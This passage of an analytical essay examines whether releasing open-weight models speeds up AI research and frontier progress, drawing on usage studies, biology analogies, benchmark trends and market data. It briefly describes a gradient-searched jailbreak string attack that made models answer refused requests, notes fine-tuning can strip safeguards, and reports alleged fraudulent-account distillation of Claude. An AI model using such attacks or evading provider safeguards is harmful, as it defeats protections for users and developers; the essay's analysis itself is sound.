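Finally, many experiments need the probabilities a model assigns to words, but most closed services return only text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test whether a model understands the situation by checking if it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The model's single most likely word might be "clothes", which would not show how it ranks the other two. Asking the model which word fits better is a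 different test, which favours models trained to answer questions. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 that has given users the probabilities of words they choose.

"Only in principle" means that a provider could solve these problems, for instance by keeping old versions available and offering the model without the surrounding product, but Michaelov and colleagues did not find one that does. The last entry in the table is "sometimes" because, as they explain, researchers studying how training data shaped a model need the data as well as the weights.

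This argument is about what researchers can validly conclude, and it doesn't measure how much faster science moves when weights are available. Such research also doesn't always need a company to release a strong commercial model. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM come with their training data and code, so they suit many of these questions better than Llama or Qwen. Companies can also study their own closed models, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it mapped concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet. They can develop new techniques on models they never release, as happened with LoRA and speculative decoding.

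### How much research uses open-weight models?

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific papers for mentions of language models and used a classifier to remove those that mentioned a model without using one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier was right about 89% of the time in tests, so individual percentages are approximate.

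Papers that use a single model family best show what researchers choose, because papers that compare several families will naturally include both open-weight and closed models. In 2023, 80.9% of the single-family papers used OpenAI's GPT. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 44.2%, and 44.0% used an open-weight family, which was Qwen in half of those papers. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family.

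These figures show that open weights are now commonly used in research, but price does not seem to be the main reason. Llama was just as free in 2026 as in 2025, yet its share of single-family papers fell from 12.0% to 8.6%, while Mistral's was only 0.8%. Authors at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the papers in 2026 but accounted for 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Dunivin concludes that researchers' choices follow markets, platforms and geography rather than a general turn to open science. A researcher who switches from GPT to Qwen may also write much the same paper, in which case the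 switch does not speed up research.

Counts of models and projects are less informative, though they do show that many people are experimenting. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. It also cites GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 public generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that nearly half of the models it tracked came from smaller organisations or ones that had released only one model.

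But developers can upload new models without discovering anything. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) treats models on Hugging Face as a family tree in which new models descend from old ones through fine-tuning, quantization, adapters or merging. One volunteer can add 13 descendants by converting a model into 13 llama.cpp formats. The paper therefore borrows an idea from the study of citations and looks at whether later developers build on a new model instead of on its predecessors. Most uploads would fail any such test because few people use them. In 2024, Cailean Osborne and colleagues found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads.

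### Do findings on small models carry over to large ones?

Outsiders mostly experiment on small models, so their work can advance the frontier only if it also applies to much larger ones. One clear success was an attack on safety training that Andy Zou and colleagues developed in 2023. They used the weights of Vicuna, a fine-tuned LLaMA, to search for strings of characters that would make a model answer requests it normally refuses. The search needed gradients, which closed services don't provide. The strings also worked on closed models, up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack might have transferred so well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. If so, its success may not show that findings from small models generally apply to large ones.

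*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA's descendants to work on safety and related problems, and reports that several of the resulting tools were later applied to closed frontier models. It does not show how much the tools improved those models. One of its examples, Llama Guard, is Meta's own work, and another, LLAMAFUZZ, uses a language model to look for bugs in ordinary software. The number of studies is also small compared with the roughly 15,800 citations the paper reports for the original LLaMA article, most of which presumably come from work that mentions LLaMA without contributing to safety.

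Improvements to training don't always transfer to other models. Muon, the optimizer from the nanoGPT speedrun, also worked, with some changes, for Moonshot's Kimi K2, a model about 8,000 times as large. But when Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer under the same conditions in 2021, most made no meaningful difference. Many of the ones that helped were minor or had been developed with the same code that Narang's team used. If published improvements often fail even on models of a similar size, they must be more likely to fail on much larger ones.

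Small experiments can also miss much of the benefit of the most important advances. In a 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for training 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale tests and the published literature together accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the computation used. A hobbyist who compared the two designs on a single graphics card would have seen only a fraction of the difference.

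### From DeepSeek to Moonshot and Z.ai

The best-documented cases of developers adopting one another's work come from China. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* describes two. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the key-value cache, in V2 in May 2024 and used it again in V3. Moonshot based Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on V3's design. In September 2025, DeepSeek introduced a form of sparse attention in which the model looks back at only the most relevant earlier tokens. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, used it in GLM-5 about five months later.

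The developers' own accounts support this history. Moonshot's technical report on K2 describes the model as similar in design to V3, but with 384 experts per layer instead of 256 and half as many attention heads. Moonshot added experts because its experiments showed that doing so improved performance, and it reduced the number of attention heads to make the model cheaper to run. When Z.ai announced GLM-5, it credited DeepSeek and explained that sparse attention lowered the cost of running the model on long texts.

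But Moonshot and Z.ai borrowed designs, which a paper can describe without any weights being released. Moonshot trained K2 from scratch on 15.5 trillion tokens, so having V3's weights didn't save it any pretraining. K2's optimizer was a version of Muon, which did not depend on anyone's released weights, although ByteByteGo credits Moonshot with inventing a new optimizer. Developers of closed models have also spread ideas through papers. Touvron and colleagues took three changes to LLaMA's architecture from earlier models, two of which, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, were closed.

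Releasing a working model still adds something to a paper, because other companies can check the model's claimed performance before they commit millions of dollars to the same design. Shared code also helps. Moonshot arranged K2's files so that software written for V3 could load them, which spared Moonshot and the companies hosting K2 a good deal of programming. Weights and detailed papers tend to be released together. DeepSeek publishes both, whereas OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, hardware or training method. If DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, it might well stop describing its methods too, so it is hard to say how much of the borrowing to attribute to the weights.

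Free borrowing could also slow research by reducing the incentive to fund it. Jamison and Yu cite a theoretical model by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which a company's rivals benefit from its openness and respond by investing less. There is little sign of this in China so far, since Moonshot and Z.ai both added their own work to what they took from DeepSeek.

### Did LLaMA's release increase research?

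To measure a release's effect, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. Habibi (2025), an economist at Bocconi University, attempted this for LLaMA in *Open Sourcing GPTs*. He compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub with that of a control group of about 4,800. The method, known as difference-in-differences, calculates

effect = (change among language-model researchers) − (change among the control group)

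on the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the release. Habibi found that LLaMA's release raised activity by 40% to 140%, depending on the measure and the method.

The assumption is doubtful here, as Habibi himself warns, because the two groups were already diverging before the release. ChatGPT is again a rival explanation, as is GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. Habibi also had no data on which researchers used LLaMA. GitHub activity measures effort, so even a correct estimate would cover only the first two steps of the argument.

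Studies of start-ups have a different problem. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2026) used Chinese company registrations up to the end of 2024 and found that the number of new firms rose after ChatGPT's release in areas with more AI expertise. The increase accounted for 6.0% of all new firms in the country and came entirely from small ones. But ChatGPT is a closed service that OpenAI didn't officially offer in mainland China. Some founders may have used Chinese models instead, a few of them open-weight, and the study's design can't separate the effects of open and closed models. At face value, the result suggests that cheap access to AI can encourage new companies even without open weights.

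None of this gives a reliable estimate of how LLaMA or a later release affected papers, patents or start-ups. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) lists the effect of open models on start-ups, patents and research efficiency among the questions that still need study. It summarises a report that Meta commissioned, and Meta would have had a strong incentive to publicise a convincing estimate. Özcan and colleagues also described studies of the economic effects as limited.

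Nagle does report related results for ordinary open-source software. In work with Nataliya Langburd Wright and Shane Greenstein, he found that countries whose programmers contribute more to open-source projects later have more start-ups. With Daniel Yue, he found that other companies, especially chip makers, contributed more to PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, after Meta transferred it to the Linux Foundation. PyTorch had been open-source for years, so the increase came from the change of ownership. Developers of open-weight models rarely transfer ownership like this. For example, Moonshot still decides what goes into the next Kimi, and outsiders can't improve the official version directly as they can with PyTorch.

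### Genes, mice and cell cultures

The most careful measurements of how access affects research come from biology. In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams examined human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera restricted redistribution and commercial use of its data until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which took at most two years. Williams compared Celera's genes with others, followed individual genes as they became public, and found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

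Not every restriction has this effect. In 2019 Williams and Bhaven Sampat studied patents on human genes, partly by comparing successful applications with rejected ones, and found that the patents had no important effect on later research. One possible explanation is that a patent holder has to publish the sequence, whereas Celera's contracts limited access to the data. If so, Celera's data resemble a model's weights, and a patent is more like a technical paper whose ideas others need permission to use.

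A 2016 study of laboratory mice by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues is the closest parallel to the claim that cheap weights bring in new people who try different things. The chemical company DuPont controlled certain genetically engineered mice and had demanded a share in discoveries that scientists made with them. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated much easier terms for academics. The study compared citations to papers on these mice with citations to papers on other laboratory mice, before and after the agreements. Research building on DuPont's mice increased. Much of the new work came from scientists and institutions that had not used the mice before, and it covered a wider range of subjects. Scientists did not create fewer new kinds of mice as a result.

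In 2011 Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, which store cell cultures and other living material and send samples to researchers. Scientists might deposit their most promising material, which would make the centres look more useful than they are. So Furman and Stern focused on whole collections that moved to a centre for unrelated reasons, such as losing funding at their previous home. After the move, papers associated with the material received over 50% more citations than comparable papers.

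These results make it plausible that free access to weights increases follow-on research, but the percentages don't apply directly to AI models. All three studies compare some genes, mice or materials with others. If scientists only switched from a public gene to a newly available one, the comparison would show a large gain even though total research had not changed. The same could happen with models, since many of the people who worked on LLaMA in 2023 might otherwise have studied OPT or BLOOM.

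Substitutes also matter. A biologist who needed one of DuPont's mice often had no good alternative, but a researcher who can't download Kimi K3 can choose from many other open models. The first strong downloadable model probably adds much more to research than the tenth. Biological resource centres also check that samples are correctly labelled, which Furman and Stern consider part of the centres' value, while Hugging Face accepts uploads from almost anyone.

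Model weights also differ from biological research materials in the computing hardware they require. A laboratory can often study a mouse or a cell culture with equipment it already has, but a university group that downloads Kimi K3 still has to buy or rent the servers to run it.

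## Do open releases make the leading laboratories move faster?

Open releases have helped other developers catch up with the leading laboratories. There is much less evidence that these releases have made the leaders improve faster, although existing measures could easily miss a modest effect.

Open releases could, in theory, speed up the leading laboratories in several ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can use whatever open developers publish while keeping their own findings secret. A strong free model might push them to release new models sooner. Cheaper AI might also attract more users, and so more investment in chips. But if frontier research depends mainly on computing power and unpublished knowledge, open developers have little to offer the leaders and may learn far more from them than they contribute. Free competitors might also reduce the revenue that pays for training.

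### Catching up and moving the frontier

Between early 2023 and January 2025, open-weight models gained 30 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, while the frontier gained 16.5. LLaMA 65B scored 109.7 in February 2023, and GPT-4, released 18 days later, scored 126.2. By January 2025, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 139.7, and the best closed model, OpenAI's o1, scored 142.7.

Frontier models hardly improved in the first year after LLaMA's release, while outsiders were adapting it. The next model to beat GPT-4's record was Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, by only 0.3 points.

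Open models have not moved closer to the frontier since R1, which was unusually close to it. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, 17.6 points more than R1. Over the same period, the closed record rose 19.8 points to 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5.

### What the leaders learn from open developers

Closed developers rarely describe their methods, so it is hard to observe what they take from public work. Their comments on R1 suggest that some of them learned more from it than others. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1. If he was right, R1's paper spread those ideas to everyone else, but OpenAI learned little from it. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that DeepSeek had done several new things that Meta was still digesting and hoped to use in its own systems, but Meta was not at the frontier in early 2025.

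The best recent evidence on what drives frontier research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

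If the pace roughly doubled and AI use explains 80% of the increase, all other causes together added about a fifth of the old pace. Open releases could be one of those causes, but so could better data or more staff. Anthropic's researchers also mostly used Anthropic's own AI.

METR's estimate is difficult to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts partly by saying the details might give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently thinks competitors would move faster if they learned what Anthropic knows. Open developers publish much of what they learn, so the leaders hold most of the knowledge that stays secret.

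### The distillation dispute

Followers can also learn from a closed model by training on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

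| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, using IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

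The post contains no reply from any of the three companies, and outsiders can't verify the attribution because the underlying records aren't included. In its 2025 Nature article on R1, DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation from OpenAI. It said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs when pretraining V3, the model underlying R1, but that some of the web pages it collected contained them. That answer doesn't cover Claude or DeepSeek's later models.

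Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Anthropic objects to the false accounts and the use of its model to build competing models. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusation in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models through distillation. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it uses it to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

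The volume of data was tiny by pretraining standards. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 17 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. But fine-tuning needs far less data, and Moonshot allegedly collected four times as many exchanges from Claude as the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its R1 distillations. Claude's answers therefore could not have replaced pretraining, but they could have made a real difference to the last stages of training, particularly in narrow skills such as tool use, where Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation works best.

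Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's performance, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. His concession is more credible because OpenAI competes with Moonshot. Properly measuring distillation's contribution would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs, which only the accused companies could do.

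Distillation helps followers catch up, but it does not directly advance the frontier. It may also make the leaders more secretive. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users partly for competitive reasons, and Anthropic is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models.

### Did R1 and K3 bring releases forward?

The most direct evidence that an open release changed a leading laboratory's plans is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a week after R1 came out. He called R1 impressive for its price, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and added, "we will pull up some releases". A few days later he told users on Reddit that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years. He also said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss that August.

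The release record shows little sign of the faster releases Altman promised. OpenAI had announced o3-mini and demonstrated the larger o3 before R1 appeared. In Epoch AI's data, six models set a new record on the Capabilities Index in the year before R1 and seven in the year after. The first of the seven, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came ten weeks after R1. Four more models set records between February and June 2026, a faster rate, but they all came before K3.

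A laboratory can also release a model earlier without developing models any faster. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so publishing a finished model a month early puts the frontier about 1.2 points ahead of schedule for that month. The next model arrives no sooner unless its development speeds up too.

Competition from closed models can also make the leading laboratories move faster. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Google's model.

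K3 drew its quickest visible responses from other Chinese companies. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 Max three days after K3's unveiling, and DeepSeek updated two of its models within a month. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a week after K3, far too soon to have trained it in response, though it could have moved the release date. By the start of September, no closed model in Epoch's data had beaten Fable 5's June record.

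On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Competition from open-weight models had not stopped the leading laboratories from discussing a slowdown, but METR found that Anthropic was still accelerating in October.

### What the frontier index can detect

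Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering. There is no visible break in the trend after R1. In August 2025, for example, GPT-5 scored 150.0, and the line predicts 150.1.

Progress had sped up before R1 appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress. On three of the four, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. An Epoch AI estimate using a single break point puts the acceleration in April 2024, nine months before R1. R1 therefore can't have started the acceleration, though it could have helped sustain it.

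A straight line is weak evidence against an effect, because only two of the 13 models, o1-mini and o1, came out before R1. They were released 96 days apart and their scores differed by 6.0 points, a rate of 23 points a year. Taking opposite ends of Epoch's 90% intervals for the two scores gives a rate anywhere from 11 to 41 points a year, which is too wide a range to tell whether R1 changed it.

A small effect would be hard to detect. If R1 had made the frontier advance 10% faster, that would have added 1.4 points a year, but Epoch's 90% range for a new record in January 2025 was more than 6 points wide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, showed with simulated data that its method could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months. An open release that doubled the pace of the whole industry would probably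 have shown up, but hardly anyone claims an effect of that size.

The line also can't show what would have happened without R1. If progress had been about to slow and competition from DeepSeek prevented it, the line would still show steady growth.

The index also leaves out models that companies haven't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that its pace was unchanged apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. The acceleration METR found becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Competition could likewise have affected work inside the laboratories months before any public score changed.

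Epoch's measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML.

### Markets, revenue and chips

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed. Instead, Alphabet and Meta raised their spending plans for the year. Alphabet's rose from $75 billion in February, mostly for data centres and servers, to more than $90 billion by October, and Meta's rose from $60–65 billion to at least $70 billion. In July 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

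Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had predicted this on the day of the crash. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In an essay that month, Amodei made the related argument that AI companies spend the savings from more efficient training on making better models, because better models are so valuable. Both men's companies benefit if investors believe them, but spending did rise. The companies were already expanding quickly before R1, so cheap open models may not have caused the increase.

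K3 triggered another sell-off in July 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets* reports that the chip manufacturer TSMC fell 7% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%, but Nvidia fell only 1.2%. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, estimated that K3 had taken $314 billion off the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company was publicly traded, so the figure is not a market price. Chip shares had already been falling since June, according to Finance News Network's *China’s MoonShot Ignites New AI Market Challenge*.

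Zhipu AI, another open developer, was among the heaviest losers. Many investors had considered it China's best, but its shares fell by almost 40% in two trading days after Moonshot AI unveiled K3. Shares in Chinese chipmakers rose. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) describes investors as unsure whether cheaper models would leave the world with too many data centres or speed up adoption. The shares moved before Moonshot had released the weights, so investors were reacting to a strong Chinese competitor as much as to an open one.

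Customers moved to cheaper models. By July 2026, nearly half of the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter went to Chinese models, up from about 11% at the start of the year, according to The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI's Affordability*. Yet the leading developers' revenue grew faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. He thought competition from open models probably held prices below what the models were worth to customers, so revenue might have grown faster without that competition.

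Falling prices explain little of this growth. Demirer and colleagues' work suggests a price elasticity of about 1.1. At that elasticity, the 40% yearly fall in prices that Zhu estimated would raise use by 75% but revenue by only 5%. People may respond more strongly over several years, but most of the growth must have come from better models and new uses for them.

Higher demand for inference doesn't necessarily speed up frontier training either. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Big Technology's readers that anything that makes tokens cheaper will raise that demand. But in the short run, inference and training compete for the same chips. Demand helps training only once the revenue from it has paid for more chips and data centres, which takes years.

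### A faster race or a smaller prize?

Some people think that open releases intensify competition between the leading laboratories. In a 2017 article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that openness in AI could worsen a race in which developers accept greater risks to be first. A leader that pauses for a few months to make a model safer may lose its lead if followers are close behind. Governments can feel the same pressure. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school suggested that K3 and other open models might make American officials question whether to slow OpenAI and Anthropic by reviewing their models before release.

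Others expect open models to shrink the reward for leading. The investor Michael Frazis argued after K3's launch that American companies would have less to invest if they could no longer charge large premiums. Meta seems to have had a similar worry. *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (City News Service, 2026) reports that Meta cited other laboratories' unauthorised use of Llama's architecture when it released Muse Spark, its first fully closed model, in April 2026. Meta has released open weights again since then, so the concern did not end its open releases. Ball went much further than Frazis, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", Scientific American reported.

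Both effects can operate at once. The reward for developing a better model is roughly

(a − b) × m

where a is the monthly profit while the model is ahead, b the monthly profit once others match it, and m the number of months until they do. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month while ahead and $0.7 billion once a closed competitor has caught up, which takes a year. A new model is then worth an extra $3.6 billion. If free models reduce b to $0.2 billion and m to six months, the reward rises to $4.8 billion, because falling behind has become so costly. If they reduce m to four months, it falls to $3.2 billion. If m is six months but free models also reduce a to $0.6 billion, as Frazis fears, the reward is only $2.4 billion.

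Economists have found the same ambiguity in other industries. In a 2005 study of British companies, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Companies that were level with their competitors innovated to get ahead, while those far behind gave up. But a 2013 study by Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data.

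In AI, the size of a lead matters most, and so far the leaders have kept charging a premium for theirs. In September 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol cost $20 per million output tokens and K3 $15, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI*, while Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 cost $10. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that competition was shifting towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness. If that continues, open releases may lead companies to put more effort into making existing abilities cheaper and more reliable, and less into extending the frontier.

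## How do falling costs change what a release decision controls?

A developer decides only once whether to publish a model's weights, but the effects depend on what people can do with those weights years later. Cheaper hardware and better software let more people run and adapt the same model each year. Other developers also learn to train equally capable models, so any one release matters less. Withholding weights therefore mostly delays the spread of a capability, and the value of the delay depends on how people use that time.

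### What a developer gives up

A company with a closed model can withdraw it, correct it, monitor how customers use it, and refuse to serve some of them. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies other people hold. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes weights itself. They advise developers to suspend a release if the model crosses certain risk thresholds. If the danger is discovered only after release, hosting companies and other outsiders must deal with it.

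The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once. With an open model, each user has to install the corrected version, and products built on the old one may keep the flaw for years. The developer also can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it can't detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source.

Licences are a weak substitute for refusing service. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but researchers linked to the Chinese military allegedly used its models, according to Özcan and colleagues. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's built-in safeguards, sometimes by accident, and anyone can pass on the altered copy.

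Closed developers' control is incomplete too. Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions and distill Claude. But Anthropic could see the traffic from those accounts, whereas Meta can't see how a copy of Llama is used on someone else's computer.

### The same file gets cheaper to use

The cost of using a fixed set of weights can fall quickly. Less than three months after LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023, QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65B model to about a sixteenth of what it had been. Meta could not have considered QLoRA when it decided how to release LLaMA, because the method did not yet exist.

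Falling hardware prices have a slower effect. Raymond estimated that a server for Kimi K3 would cost 100 to 200 million yen. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that a given sum buys 30% more computation each year. At that rate, the same capacity would cost 27 to 54 million yen in five years. This decline isn't guaranteed, as the price of an RTX 5090 has more than tripled since its launch. Prices for AI services have fallen faster than hardware costs, but partly because newer models do the same work with less computation, which doesn't make an older model cheaper to run.

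Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most a well-resourced group could get it to do, whereas a closed model can be judged with its provider's safeguards in place. They conclude that a capability acceptable in a closed service may be too dangerous to release openly. But even a careful test can use only the methods available at the time.

### The access effect and the performance effect

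Falling costs also let more people train capable models from scratch. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express a model's performance p as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on computation, fₕ converts money into arithmetic operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better training methods improve fₐ. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that a given performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first.

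Suppose that chips and methods together make training three times as efficient each year, and that training a model with a certain capability now costs $1 billion. A company with $100 million to spend can train such a model after 2.1 years, and a university with $1 million after 6.3. But by the time the company succeeds, a leader spending $1 billion can train a model that would cost $10 billion today, so the leader is still ahead. Actual costs have sometimes fallen faster. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

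The leader's advantage disappears if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate program would add little. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, followers will eventually do it as well as the leaders.

Publishing weights cuts the waits of 2.1 and 6.3 years to zero for anyone who can afford to run the model. The leader no longer has the model's capabilities to itself, though it may still be the first to reach the next one.

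### How a training threshold loses its grip

Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The threshold stands in for capability, which is harder to measure in advance. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations.

If a capability needs 10²⁵ training operations today and efficiency improves threefold each year, it will need 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, in two years. With a sixfold yearly gain, it will need 2.8 × 10²³. The table also includes two higher estimates of the yearly gain, and gives costs at DeepSeek-V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour. The last column shows when one gaming card, a fifth as fast as one of DeepSeek's chips, could do the training in a year of constant use.

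| Yearly gain | Operations needed in two years | Cost in two years | Years until one card is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | $16 million | – |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million | 7.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | $450,000 | 4.7 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²² | $63,000 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ | $4,500 | 2.1 |

The last column ignores the card's limited memory, and all the figures leave out improvements in chips. A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but the lower threshold will also cover many harmless models. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that developers will eventually be able to train capable models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. Barnett thinks control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

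Someone who starts from published weights can already stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning s1 took seven GPU-hours, which at DeepSeek's training speed per GPU is about 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the threshold.

### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 results on two standard collections of text. They found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (95% interval roughly 1.8 to 5.3). This estimate covers only pretraining.

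In the 2025 paper behind the Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead and estimated a sixfold yearly gain. As a check, they looked for newer models that matched older ones with less computation. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training computation. The gap in a pair like this may reflect differences between companies as much as progress over time.

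The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least training computation any model had used to reach each of several scores on an Artificial Analysis index. The median yearly efficiency gain was 16-fold, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Gains at individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so neither summary is very precise. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

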